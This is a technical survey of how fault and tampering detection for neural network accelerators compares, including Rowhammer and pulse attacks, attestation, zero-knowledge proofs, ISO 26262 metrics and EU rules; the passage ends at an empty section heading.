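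The test usually misses transient faults because it runs separately from the processing of real images. A permanent fault can also corrupt results until the next test. With one test per second and 25 images per second, the device can process up to 25 images before the test detects the fault.

A chip can run short tests on itself when it would otherwise be idle. *Imagination Delivers Safety without Compromise in Automotive* (Brash, 2024) describes an Imagination Technologies GPU that pairs parallel threads, gives them test inputs when they are idle, and compares their outputs to find broken arithmetic circuits. The company says that the GPU's safety mechanisms together detect more than 90% of single faults, and that the idle-time tests cost two to three times less than traditional methods. The announcement gives no measurements for the idle-time tests alone, and a busy GPU has less time to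 run them.

Turco and colleagues, a group at the Polytechnic University of Turin, decide when to test by looking at the scores. They found that the faults that had escaped their range check changed the answer only when the two highest scores were close together. This happened for about 5.5% of images, and the device then runs a set of test images before it trusts the answer. The team chose the images so that each new one exposed as many remaining faults as possible:

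| Test images per set | Wrong answers caught | Dangerous faults caught | Extra inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (range check only) | 98.53% | 17.22% | none |
| 1 | 99.11% | 51.32% | about 6% |
| 5 | 99.62% | 86.75% | about 28% |
| 9 | 99.66% | 91.67% | about 50% |
| 21 | 99.67% | 92.50% | about 116% |

The last column is calculated with the team's overhead formula. With 21 test images, the method needs more inferences than running every image twice, so five to nine test images are a more sensible choice. Spreading the tests out would reduce the overhead further. At 25 images per second, running one test image each second would add 4% more inferences, but getting through all 21 would take 21 seconds, and a dangerous fault could stay active for that long.

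The simulated faults were also easier to find than the results suggest, because they all changed stored weights, and an ordinary checksum over the weight memory would catch any single changed bit. The test images would be more useful for detecting broken arithmetic circuits, which such a checksum can't detect, but the experiment didn't test any.

### Choosing a combination

| Check | Faults detected | Faults missed | Cost | Delay |
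|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum, exact integers | Transient and permanent errors in multiplications; changed weights if the sums were stored in advance | Errors that cancel, some swaps, inputs that were wrong from the start, later steps such as rounding | 6–23% more time on an embedded GPU (partly modelled); 10–30% on a small processor with duplicated instructions | One layer |
| Freivalds's check | Any wrong product, with a probability the designer chooses | At most 1/2ᵏ of wrong products after k checks; wrong inputs; later steps | About 3n² multiply-accumulates per check | One multiplication |
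| Range restriction (Ranger) | Values above the normal range, which it reduces without an alarm | Errors within the range, including zeros | About 0.5% more operations | None |
| Emulated Integrity Replica | Transient faults that affect the recalculated results | Faults in results it doesn't recalculate; it can't repair permanent faults | Processor time; no second accelerator | Until the next comparison, then about 108 ms to recover |
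| Hybrid network | False "stop sign" answers for other shapes; errors in the repeated filter | Missed stop signs; errors in unprotected classes | Not measured in hardware | Until the shape test ends |
| Supervising network (ESupNNet) | Many misclassifications caused by altered parameters | 5–9% of these in tests; effect on arithmetic faults unknown | About 1% more parameters, plus repeats after false alarms | One inference |
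| Self-test | Permanent faults that change a test result | Transient faults between tests; permanent faults that the test inputs don't expose | One inference per test image | Until the next test |

The detection rates behind this table can't be used to rank the methods, because each study tested different faults. Khosla flipped bits in computed products, Cano-Páez and colleagues flipped bits in parameters, and the Turin group simulated lasting changes to weights. A method that catches 95% of one kind of fault may catch a far smaller share of another.

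The choice of which checks to combine depends mainly on the faults each one misses. For example, a sorting machine might run an 8-bit classifier on 25 images per second. Checksums with stored sums can cover the multiplications and the weights on every image, while the processor runs the rounding, the activation functions and the final choice of class twice. One test image per second, sent along the same path as the camera's images, would find many lasting faults in the parts between the camera's memory and the sorting arm. On a small processor, these checks might add 15% to 35% to the running time, compared with 100% for a second full run. They would still miss a brief disturbance that changes the image before the first layer reads it, unless ECC protects the image memory.

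## Deliberate tampering and proof to a distant party

Most of the detection rates in the earlier sections were measured with natural radiation or randomly injected faults. They don't carry over to an attacker, who chooses where and when the fault occurs. If a check detects 99% of all single-bit flips in a network's weights, it misses one random flip in a hundred, but an attacker who knows how the check works can choose a flip that it misses every time.

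The stored checksum for the two-class network can't detect an attacker who exchanges the weights of the two classes. For the input (2, 3), the check requires the two scores to add up to 27. After the exchange, A has the weights (1, 3) and B has (5, 2). The scores become 11 and 16, so B wins, but they still add up to 27 and the check passes. Random weightings like those in Freivalds's check would probably expose the exchange, provided that the attacker can't read or replace them.

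Random fault rates also don't predict how often deliberate faults will occur. Two independent faults within an hour are extremely rare by chance, but an attacker can cause both. A delay of two clock cycles between lockstep cores helps less against an attacker who can repeat a disturbance two cycles later.

### Electromagnetic pulses on a Neural Compute Stick

In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) tested a small USB accelerator with short electromagnetic pulses. They present the work as a reliability study, but attackers with physical access can use the same kind of pulse. The team removed the stick's casing, searched for sensitive spots on the chip and then concentrated on one. Each trial used a single pulse and 512 photographs. The team ran 256 trials for each of three image classifiers with the pulse during the inferences,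 and another 256 with the pulse one second before them.

The table combines all 1,536 trials. The ranges show how much the six combinations of network and timing differed.

| Outcome | Share of trials | Range | Proposed detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within one percentage point of normal | 48% | 25–68% | None needed |
| Smaller change in accuracy, up to 50 points | 7% | 0–23% | Compare two accelerators, or vote among three |
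| Collapse that lasts until the model is reloaded | 25% | 18–31% | Classify known reference images regularly |
| Stick hangs or disconnects | 20% | 12–40% | Watchdog timer, then a power cycle |

The lasting drop in accuracy is the most dangerous outcome, because the stick keeps returning answers without an error message. Accuracy fell from 71–78% to below 5%, and reloading the model restored it every time.

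For ResNet-50, the team recorded the full outputs of 22 such events. In 12 of them, the network gave every image the same class, much like the accelerator that output "bird" 39 times. The class varied between events with the same pulse settings, so an attacker using this method could disrupt the classifier without controlling which class it gave. In the other 10 events, about 23% of the classifications still matched those of the intact network. Checking a single reference image would therefore miss almost a quarter of these events, while checking five would miss fewer than one in a thousand if their results were independent.

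The attack's success depended heavily on where the pulses were aimed. When the team sent pulses to 2,750 random positions before inference, only three (about 0.1%) caused a lasting collapse. At the chosen spot, pulses with the same timing did so in 18% to 29% of trials. An engineer who tested only random positions would have underestimated the attacker's success rate by a factor of roughly 200.

Pulses on the idle stick caused about as many lasting collapses as pulses during inference (190 and 188 of 768 trials). Checking the model only when it is loaded is therefore not enough. The stick's software cannot read the weights back, so Kučerák and colleagues recommend using reference images instead of repeatedly checking the weights. They tested only one stick and did no equally long run without pulses, so the exact rates may not hold for other units.

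### Flipped weights on graphics processors

An attacker who can run a program on the device may not need to touch it. In a Rowhammer attack, the program accesses some rows of memory so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose charge and their bits flip. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated this for the first time on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 for workstations. They produced only eight flips, but one was enough to ruin a network with 16-bit floating-point weights:

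| Flipped bit in one weight | ResNet-50 accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| Lowest fraction bit | 80.26% | 80.24% |

These are the worst results from 50 attempts, each on a different weight. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy almost all the accuracy of the five networks tested.

Attacks on 8-bit integer weights, which have no exponent, would generally need more bit flips. *MAED* (Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues, 2026) lists two earlier attacks on weights that required between 11 and 23 flips and detailed knowledge of the network.

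NVIDIA responded by advising customers to switch on ECC. The advice also covered its embedded Jetson line, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. AMD's *GPUHammer* (2025) likewise suggests ECC for AMD cards with the same type of memory. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory.

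ECC stopped the attacks known at the time, but not their successor. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC off. These included 387 double flips that ECC could detect but not repair, and two triple flips that it would miss. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one unrepairable error per hour, each of which made the card unusable until a reset. The team also took control of the computer using errors that ECC failed to stop.

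NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), a notice from the research computing consortium OSG, NVIDIA says customers should combine ECC with hardware that restricts which parts of main memory the card can access. Neither ECC alone nor a new driver fully solves the problem.

These attacks require the attacker to run their own program on the graphics processor. On a sorting machine that runs only its maker's software, the attacker would have to break in first. A car computer that also runs other companies' apps would be more exposed, although the experiments used workstation cards and don't show how easily bits in the car computer's memory would flip.

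Attackers can also corrupt a network's calculations without changing its weights. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that used Rowhammer, with ECC off, to gain write access to all of the GPU's memory and change one instruction in NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. A check of the weights would not have detected the attack, because they were all still correct.

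### Which defence covers what

Signing a model lets the device detect changes to the file before using it. The maker calculates a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a private key. The device holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. With secure boot, a fixed start-up program checks the next program's signature before running it, each program does the same for the one after it, and the last program checks the model.

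The hash has to be cryptographic. A simple checksum detects random bit flips well, but an attacker can usually adjust a few unimportant weights until the altered file has the original checksum.

Suppose someone replaces the two-class model in storage with the version in which A and B have exchanged weights. Secure boot would stop the device from starting with this model, but without signatures it starts normally. ECC and lockstep raise no alarm, as with any weight that was already wrong when the device received it. Both cores run the loaded model correctly and calculate 11 and 16, so the device reports B. Repeated hashing helps only if the device compares the hash with a signed value. If the expected hash is in an ordinary file beside the model, the attacker can replace both.

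| Defence | Model replaced before start-up | Weight flipped after loading | Program changed after loading | Pulse during a calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model and secure boot | Detected | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Repeated weight hash, compared with a signed value | Detected | Detected at the next check | Missed | Missed |
| ECC | Missed | Single flips repaired, some multiple flips missed | Single flips repaired, changes made by software missed | Missed unless it flips stored bits |
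| Lockstep with shared memory | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected unless both copies make the same error |

Hashing the program along with the weights would expose changes to the program, but users can't normally inspect the code in a graphics processor's memory. As with self-tests, the device also keeps using altered weights until the next check.

A signature also remains valid on an old model, so an attacker could reinstall a version with a known weakness. Secure boot would accept it unless the device uses a counter to reject older versions. An attacker who steals the maker's private key can sign any model, and secure boot will accept it.

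Some checks can detect the effects of a pulse during a calculation using fewer resources than lockstep. Researchers have used a laser to make a microcontroller skip single instructions in its activation functions. Ahmadi and colleagues detect this by working backwards from the result. For the sigmoid function, y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so 1/y − 1 must equal e⁻ˣ. When x = 2, the correct y is 0.881, and both sides are about 0.135. If the processor skips the step that changes the sign of x, y becomes 0.119 and 1/y − 1 is about 7.39, so the check fails.

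The method detected nearly all simulated faults and increased clock cycles on a microcontroller by less than 1%. It doesn't protect the weights, and an attacker who can skip two instructions might also skip the comparison.

### Checking a device from a distance

All these defences report to the device itself. An insurer investigating an accident, or a customer buying classified satellite images, doesn't control the device and may not trust the person who does. There are three main ways to give such a party evidence:

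| | Attestation | Re-execution | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed beforehand | Hash of the approved program and model | Hash of the model and a log of inputs and outputs | Commitment to the weights |
| What it shows | Protected hardware loaded this program and model | The checked outputs match a second calculation | The output follows from the committed weights and the stated input |
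| What the verifier must trust | The chip maker, the protected hardware and the device's arithmetic | Whoever repeats the calculation | The cryptography, the translation of the network and sometimes a setup procedure |
| Wrong result from a broken multiplier | Missed | Detected if someone checks that inference | Detected, because the wrong result has no valid proof |

In attestation, the verifier sends the device a fresh random number. A protected part of the chip hashes the loaded program and model, adds the random number and signs this report with a key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones. The random number prevents the device from reusing an old report. The program can also have the hardware sign each image's hash together with the class the network assigned to it.

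Attestation is fast, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that the verifier has to trust the hardware vendor and the protected environment. The signature also doesn't show that the arithmetic was right, since a chip with a broken multiplier will still sign its wrong answer. If the network runs on an accelerator outside the protected environment, the verifier needs evidence about that accelerator too. Attestation identifies the model and lockstep checks its execution, so the two complement each other.

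In re-execution, the verifier or someone it trusts runs the same model on the recorded input. This works best with exactly repeatable integer inference. Xia and colleagues also describe schemes in which several providers run the same calculation and a referee settles disputes, so only one provider has to be honest.

Repeating every inference would require sending every image, but a random sample may be enough. A camera with 25 images per second produces 2.16 million results a day. The device first sends a hash of the whole day's log, so it can't change the entries later, and the verifier then picks 300 at random to repeat. If 1% of the results are wrong, the probability that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If an attacker falsified only one result that day, the sample would almost certainly miss it, so an accident investigator should repeat the inferences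 from just before the accident.

### How a cryptographic proof works

Re-execution requires the verifier, or someone it trusts, to have the model. A zero-knowledge proof can let the verifier check a result while the weights stay secret. The prover, usually the company that owns the network, first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that it can't later match to different weights. For each result, it then produces a proof that anyone can check against the commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) reviews zkCNN, a system of this kind for image classifiers. zkCNN's security definition requires that a prover can't get a prediction accepted if the committed network would give a different one for the same input.

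Many of these systems check the multiplications with a method called sumcheck. In the original two-class network, A's score for the input (2, 3) is 5 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 16. The weights 5 and 2 lie on the line w(t) = 5 − 3t at t = 0 and t = 1, and the inputs 2 and 3 lie on x(t) = 2 + t. The proof then works as follows:

1. The prover claims a score of 16 and sends the product of the two lines, g(t) = 10 − t − 3t².
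2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 10 + 6 = 16.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say t = 4, and calculates g(4) = −42.
4. The prover reveals w(4) = −7 and shows that this value fits the commitment. The verifier calculates x(4) = 6 from the input and checks that −7 × 6 = −42.

If the prover claimed a score of 20, it would have to send a different polynomial, such as 12 − t − 3t². This passes the second step, since 12 + 8 = 20, but it gives −40 at t = 4 and so fails the last step. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of t, and real systems choose t from an enormous range of numbers, so a false claim almost never passes. For a sum of 2ⁿ terms, the method needs n such rounds. Activation functions are harder to express this way, so the prover typically shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table of permitted pairs. To hide the weights completely,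 a real system also has to mask the values it reveals.

The proof applies to the proof system's version of the network. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) explains that such systems replace floating-point numbers with fixed-point approximations, so if the device runs a floating-point network, a valid proof may concern a slightly different function. An 8-bit integer network is easier to represent accurately, but the proof still has to use the same rounding rules as the device. In ZKTorch, the verifier also has to trust that at least one participant in a shared setup procedure was honest. In every system, the verifier needs to know that the commitment belongs to the approved model.

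### Can a proof meet an embedded deadline?

ZKTorch can prove ResNet-50 and every other model in MLPerf's edge inference suite, a standard set of benchmarks, on a single server. Most of the recent timings are for language models, which process text in short pieces called tokens. Xia and colleagues collected these figures:

| System | Model | Proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 s per inference | Server processor |
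| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 0.34 s per token | Server processor |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 0.69 s per token | Server processor |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.30 s per token | Server processor |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | One A100 data-centre GPU |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 0.019 s per token | One H100 data-centre GPU |

The systems use different security levels and input lengths, so the table isn't a ranking. Some other published figures are estimates. *NanoZK* (2026) gives about two minutes for GPT-2 with 12 parallel workers, projected from measurements on smaller layers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies a proof system to the very large language model DeepSeek-V3 and calls the process computationally intensive.

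A device that classifies 25 images per second would need a proof every 40 milliseconds. GPT-2 needs about 124 million multiply-accumulates per token, one for each weight, while Mali's zebra crossing detector needs 37.1 million per image. If proving time scales with this number, DeepProve would take roughly 0.1 seconds per image on a server processor, which is 2.5 times the time available. A small embedded chip would take far longer. Checking the proof took another 1 to 3.7 seconds in DeepProve's published tests.

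Even with the fastest system in the table, a car can't wait for a proof before it brakes. That system averages well under 40 milliseconds per token on a model hundreds of times larger than most embedded classifiers, but it uses a data-centre GPU, and that average doesn't show how soon a finished proof would be available. Its proofs are also between 4.4 and 7.9 MiB, so sending one per image would take at least 110 MiB per second, which is too much for most embedded devices.

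Proofs are more useful after the event. The device can act at once and keep a signed log, and a server can later prove the few results that someone disputes. The proof shows whether the network outputs the logged class for the logged image, but the investigator still needs evidence that the car acted on that class. If the verifier can see the model and the image, re-execution can check the same result with a tiny fraction of the computation. A proof is worth the extra computation mainly when the owner has to keep the weights secret from the verifier.

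None of these methods shows that the camera image was genuine. Someone can hold a photograph of an empty road in front of the lens, or disconnect the camera and feed in yesterday's recording. The device will classify the false image correctly, and the attestation, the repeated calculation and the proof will all be valid. A camera that signs each image with a time and a serial number makes an old recording harder to pass off as new, but it would still sign the image of a photograph held in front of its lens.

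## What guarantee a deployed classifier needs

An engineer can't build to the requirement "the device must execute its network correctly", and an assessor can't check it. A usable requirement specifies which faults the checks must detect, what share of them, how quickly, and how the machine then reacts. For a robot arm with a camera that looks for people, it might read:

*The checks detect at least 99% of the dangerous transient and permanent faults in the accelerator and its memory, weighted by how often they occur, and send a stop command within 200 milliseconds of the fault.*

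If any part is left out, the requirement becomes easy to meet and nearly worthless. A maker who can choose the faults can test only single flipped bits in the weights, which an ordinary checksum over the memory detects. One self-test per night would be enough if there were no time limit, and recording the fault in a log file that nobody reads would be enough if no reaction were prescribed.

### How long a fault may last

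The time limit comes from the fault-tolerant time interval, which Abella and colleagues describe as the longest time a fault can remain uncontrolled without creating a hazard. The interval ends only when the system works normally again or has reached its safe state, so it includes the time a machine takes to stop.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot arm at 1.6 metres per second, and the camera watches a zone that begins 0.8 metres from the arm's reach. The person covers this distance in 500 milliseconds. In the worst case, the accelerator fails just as the person steps into the zone. If the arm needs 300 milliseconds to stop, the system has 200 milliseconds, or five images at 25 per second, to detect the fault and send the stop command.

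Running every image twice and comparing the results would reveal a lasting fault after about 40 milliseconds, or about 80 if the system waits for two mismatches in a row. Running one test image per second could take a second to reveal it, by which time the person has reached the arm. If the designer starts the zone 2.1 metres from the arm, however, the person needs 1.3 seconds to get there, which leaves enough time for one test per second and the stop. The test would still miss a disturbance that spoils the result for a single image, but the next image corrects that mistake 40 milliseconds later.

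A robot arm is safe when stopped, so its checks only have to detect a fault, not correct the result. Engineers call such a machine fail-safe. A fail-operational machine has no safe state it can switch to, so it must keep working after a fault.

For cars, the requirement depends on who is driving. At automation Level 2, where a driver supervises the car, NVIDIA requires its systems to detect a failure and return control to the driver. At Levels 3 and 4, the system has to keep operating safely until the car reaches a "minimal-risk condition", such as being stopped at the roadside. Individual parts of a fail-operational system may still fail. Abella and colleagues give the example of a braking system in which the working units outvote a failed one. If such faults become too frequent, the car can limit its speed.

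### The hardware measures in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 has three measures for random hardware faults. Let λ be the rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware, and λᵤ the rate of those that can cause harm on their own and escape every check. A latent fault does no harm by itself and goes unnoticed until a second fault occurs, like a comparator stuck at "equal". Let λₗ be the rate of latent faults. The first two measures are then:

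Single-point fault metric = 1 − λᵤ / λ

Latent fault metric = 1 − λₗ / (λ − λᵤ)

The third is the expected rate at which hardware faults violate a safety goal, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians". This rate includes violations caused by two faults in combination.

| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
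| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Failure rate | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

Suppose an accelerator has 500 FIT of dangerous faults. Checks with 99% diagnostic coverage leave 5 FIT undetected, while checks with 96% leave 20 FIT. In a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year, that is about two undetected dangerous faults a year at 99% coverage and eight at 96%. The ASIL D limit of 10 FIT applies to everything that can violate the same safety goal, including the camera, the power supply and the brake controller. An accelerator with 5 undetected FIT uses half the limit, and one with 20 exceeds it alone.

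The single-point fault metric can be higher than the coverage because λ also includes harmless faults. If the accelerator has another 1,500 FIT of faults that can't cause harm, 96% coverage gives 1 − 20/2,000 = 99%. This meets the ASIL D target with 20 FIT still undetected, which is why the standard also limits the failure rate itself.

Suppose that all 500 FIT of the accelerator's faults are dangerous, that the checks detect 99% of them, and that the checking circuit adds 60 FIT of faults, each of which would keep it from raising an alarm. If nobody tests this circuit, the latent fault metric is 1 − 60/(560 − 5) = 89.2%, just short of the target. A start-up test that finds 90% of the circuit's faults raises the metric to 98.9%.

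### Where a coverage figure comes from

Likhopoy, Park and colleagues, in *Functional Safety Workflow of Internal IP (NPU) Within Large Automotive IC*, describe how engineers from Samsung and Siemens obtained such a figure for a neural network accelerator in a car chip. They wanted to show the 90% needed for ASIL B and added 1.21 percentage points as a margin of error. They set an expected coverage for each block of the accelerator and weighted it by the block's share of the total fault rate, which they took to be proportional to its number of transistors:

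| Block | Share of the fault rate | Expected coverage of the self-test |
|---|---|---|
| Two main processing units | 62.7% | 96% |
| Memory access | 17.9% | 90% |
| Third processing unit | 10.9% | 80% |
| Peripheral logic | 6.5% | 80% |
| Controller | 2.0% | 60% |
| Weighted total | | 91.4% |

An unweighted average of the six blocks would be only 83.7%. The controller's low coverage reduces the weighted figure by less than one percentage point because the block is small. The weighting reflects how often faults occur but not how much damage each one does, although control faults often corrupt more of the output than arithmetic faults.

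In the self-test, a processor starts a watchdog timer, sends test data through the accelerator and compares a checksum of the output with a stored value. The engineers ran the test on an emulator, a machine that imitates the chip, first without faults and then with one signal at a time stuck at 0 or 1. They needed several rounds to reach the expected coverage. They report that ordinary application software is a poor test because it doesn't use all of the accelerator's functions. Test data from the middle of the number range worked better than extreme values, because the accelerator often clips an extreme value to the same limit even when one bit has changed, which hides the fault.

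Faults that neither trigger the alarm nor change the output are the weak point, because an engineer has to judge whether each one is harmless or the test was too weak to expose it. In one of the paper's examples, a signal stuck at 1 had no effect because the test read it only when it should have been 1. Likhopoy and colleagues accept that this can count as a safe fault, but a different image might need a 0 at that point.

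Whether a chip passes can depend on which faults are judged harmless. Suppose 850 of 1,000 injected faults trigger the alarm, 50 change the output without triggering it, and 100 neither trigger the alarm nor change the output. If those 100 are harmless, the coverage is 850/900, or 94%. If they are all dangerous, it is 85%, which is too low for ASIL B.

The 96% reduction in faulty executions that Tedeschi and colleagues measured for Safe-NEureka is not 96% diagnostic coverage either. They injected only transient faults, whereas the Samsung campaign covered only permanent ones, and a figure for the whole accelerator needs both. The mix of faults injected into Safe-NEureka may also differ from the mix in the field. An accelerator's coverage could therefore be lower or higher than 96%. Suppose 300 of its 500 FIT come from transient faults and 200 from permanent ones. If its checks detect 96%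 of the transient faults but only 60% of the permanent ones, 12 + 80 = 92 FIT remain, and the coverage is about 82%. If they instead detect more than 96% of the permanent faults, the coverage is above 96%.

### Sharing the requirement between two chips

ISO 26262 allows a designer to split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, each of which can meet the safety requirement alone. The pair can be two ASIL B elements, an ASIL C element and an ASIL A element, or an ASIL D element and one with no safety rating.

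Splitting an ASIL D requirement between two ASIL B accelerators relaxes the rules for specifying, reviewing and testing each one, but the pair must still meet the ASIL D hardware targets of 99%, 90% and 10 FIT. If each accelerator has 500 FIT of dangerous faults and 1% of them affect both (a beta factor of 1%), shared faults account for 5 of the 10 FIT allowed. At 10%, they reach 50 FIT, and the pair misses the target unless other checks catch most of them.

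Pairing an ASIL D element with an unrated one is attractive for neural networks because a small lockstep microcontroller can supervise a large, unprotected chip. Abella and colleagues consider this sufficient for fail-safe applications if the microcontroller can manage every error in the large chip and reach the safe state in time. This is hard because a wrong "no pedestrian" output looks as plausible as a correct one.

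The microcontroller therefore has to arrange checks whose results it can verify, such as test images or double execution. The coverage of the accelerator depends on these checks, because the microcontroller's ASIL D rating only makes the comparison of results and the reaction to a mismatch trustworthy.

Abella and colleagues propose a "safety island", a supervising processor that could also reset parts of the large chip or switch it to a reduced mode. Connecting the island directly to the large chip's internal buses lets it monitor more and react almost immediately, but ties it to one chip design. A separate piece of silicon in the same package is easier to reuse and less exposed to faults that affect both chips, but it reacts more slowly and can't monitor everything. If the island can only switch the large chip off, neither version is enough for a driverless car, because the car still needs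 a working computer to drive it.

### Standards for chips that run AI

The hardware rules in IEC 61508 apply to programmable electronics in general, and the standard has no separate failure targets for chips that run neural networks. A new part on complex semiconductors, IEC 61508-2-1, was under development in December 2025.

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) is a specification for safety and AI in road vehicles. It has a section on applying the ISO 26262 series to AI systems, so a car maker can't treat it as a replacement for the hardware measures above.

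ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) covers both the use of AI inside safety functions and the use of conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment. It has sections on AI hardware, evaluating vulnerability to random hardware failures, and supervisors that keep a system within safe limits. Because it is a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer can't claim a coverage level by following it.

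Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to fill this gap. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The British standards body BSI reports that experts in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. It is still a draft. The latest stage recorded for Part 3, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, is the close of voting and comments on the committee draft on 11 April 2026. Makers will probably need the examples in Part 3 most, since the existing hardware standards give little guidance on neural networks.

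The most specific advice for factories comes from ISO's draft *Safety of machinery* (2026), a revision of ISO 13849-2 that is not specifically about AI. Its new annex on soft errors, or transient bit flips, rules out offline processor and memory tests as a defence and recommends checks during operation, such as ECC, running a program twice, or comparing redundant channels. Even identical channels work well against soft errors, because soft errors, unlike voltage drops, have local causes.

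The annex also estimates a soft error rate for a microcontroller with two gigabytes of working memory, of which only about one megabyte holds safety software. At 100 FIT per megabyte, and assuming half of the errors are dangerous, the rate of dangerous errors is 50 FIT.

For a neural network, this calculation must also include the weights, because they are safety-relevant too. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, which take up 25 megabytes as 8-bit integers. The same assumptions would give 1,250 FIT. Performance level d, the second-highest of the five levels in ISO 13849, requires fewer than 1,000 FIT of dangerous failures. Assuming that half of the errors are dangerous is very pessimistic for a network that masks most bit flips, but a manufacturer would need measurements to justify a lower share. Adding ECC to the memory is usually simpler.

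### What European law requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those inside the system. Makers may use redundancy, backup plans or fail-safe plans. The law's preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, gives the example of a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation. Article 15 sets no figures for coverage, fault rate or reaction time, so makers will have to take these from technical standards.

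The article does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A maker can keep selling a type of device that was on the market before the relevant date, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

The same regulation exempted machinery from the direct application of Article 15. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Road vehicles were already exempt because the EU regulates them through type approval. Article 15 will therefore apply directly to a classifier in a medical device or a lift, but not to one in an industrial robot or a car.

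The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the gap before the new AI requirements take effect, during which machinery has no AI-specific rules on matters such as data governance and bias.

The gap is smaller for platform integrity. Under the European Union's existing requirements for machinery, a fault in the hardware or logic of a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. Protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command. Makers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, which in practice should include a network's weights. These rules are worded more strictly than Article 15, which requires systems to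 be "as resilient as possible".

### A sorting camera, a robot and a driverless car

The same classifier can need very different checks in different machines. The times in this table are examples:

| | Sorting camera with a human reviewer | Robot safety zone | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from an undetected fault | Wrongly sorted goods | Injury | Fatal crash |
| Reaction | Hold back recent goods, reload the model | Stop the arm | Drive on to a safe place |
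| Time for detection | Minutes | 200 milliseconds | A few images |
| Sufficient checks | Watchdog timer, regular test images | Every image checked, ECC, self-tests, lockstep supervisor | The same in two independent computers that can each drive |

A factory's sorting camera hardly needs any checks if a reviewer looks at every item before it ships, because the reviewer will catch wrong answers whatever their cause. More often, the reviewer sees only the items that the camera rejects. A camera stuck on "good" would then send every defective item to customers unreviewed. Testing the camera every minute with one image of a good item and one of a defective item would expose this fault. If the camera sorts two items per second and the factory holds back the last minute's output, workers have to recheck about 120 items when a test fails.

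Running every image twice would be wasteful here because the risk is lower. Under EU law, AI used only for non-safety aspects of quality control doesn't count as performing a safety function. A camera used to remove glass splinters from food is different, since a splinter it misses could injure customers.

The robot needs to check its calculations for every image that the safety function relies on, because "the zone is empty" is always a plausible answer. It could run the network twice and require the integer results to match exactly, or it could combine checksums with duplicated rounding, activation and classification steps. If both executions run on one accelerator, they should use different arithmetic units. Test images of a person in the zone help find permanent faults that affect both executions.

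A lockstep microcontroller should make the comparison and control the arm's power. ISO's draft recommends reaching the safe state by removing energy where possible. In this design, the arm moves only while the microcontroller keeps renewing a permission signal, so the arm also halts if the microcontroller stops working. False alarms reduce production time, but they don't injure anyone.

The maker can use a cheaper design if it doesn't need the camera for safety. A laser scanner with conventional electronics can stop the arm whenever anything enters the zone, while the classifier only slows the arm early to avoid unnecessary stops. The scanner then has to meet the safety requirement, and a watchdog and occasional test images are enough for the classifier, provided that none of its answers can override the scanner.

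A driverless car on a motorway can't switch off its computer when two results differ. It needs a second computer that can take over, and each computer must detect its own faults, because a mismatch between the two isn't enough to tell which one is right. They also need separate power supplies, and there must be evidence that a single event is unlikely to disable both. The computers, sensors and brakes together have to meet the ASIL D limits.

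The second computer runs alone only briefly. If it has a fault rate of 500 FIT and the car needs one minute to reach a safe place, the probability that it fails in that minute is about 8 in a billion. But if it was last tested 1,000 driving hours ago, the probability that it was already broken can be as high as 1 in 2,000, which is 60,000 times greater. Testing the backup regularly therefore matters far more than adding protection during that minute. The tests should include the switch-over itself, since a working backup can't help if it never receives control.

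### Do hardware figures give false comfort?

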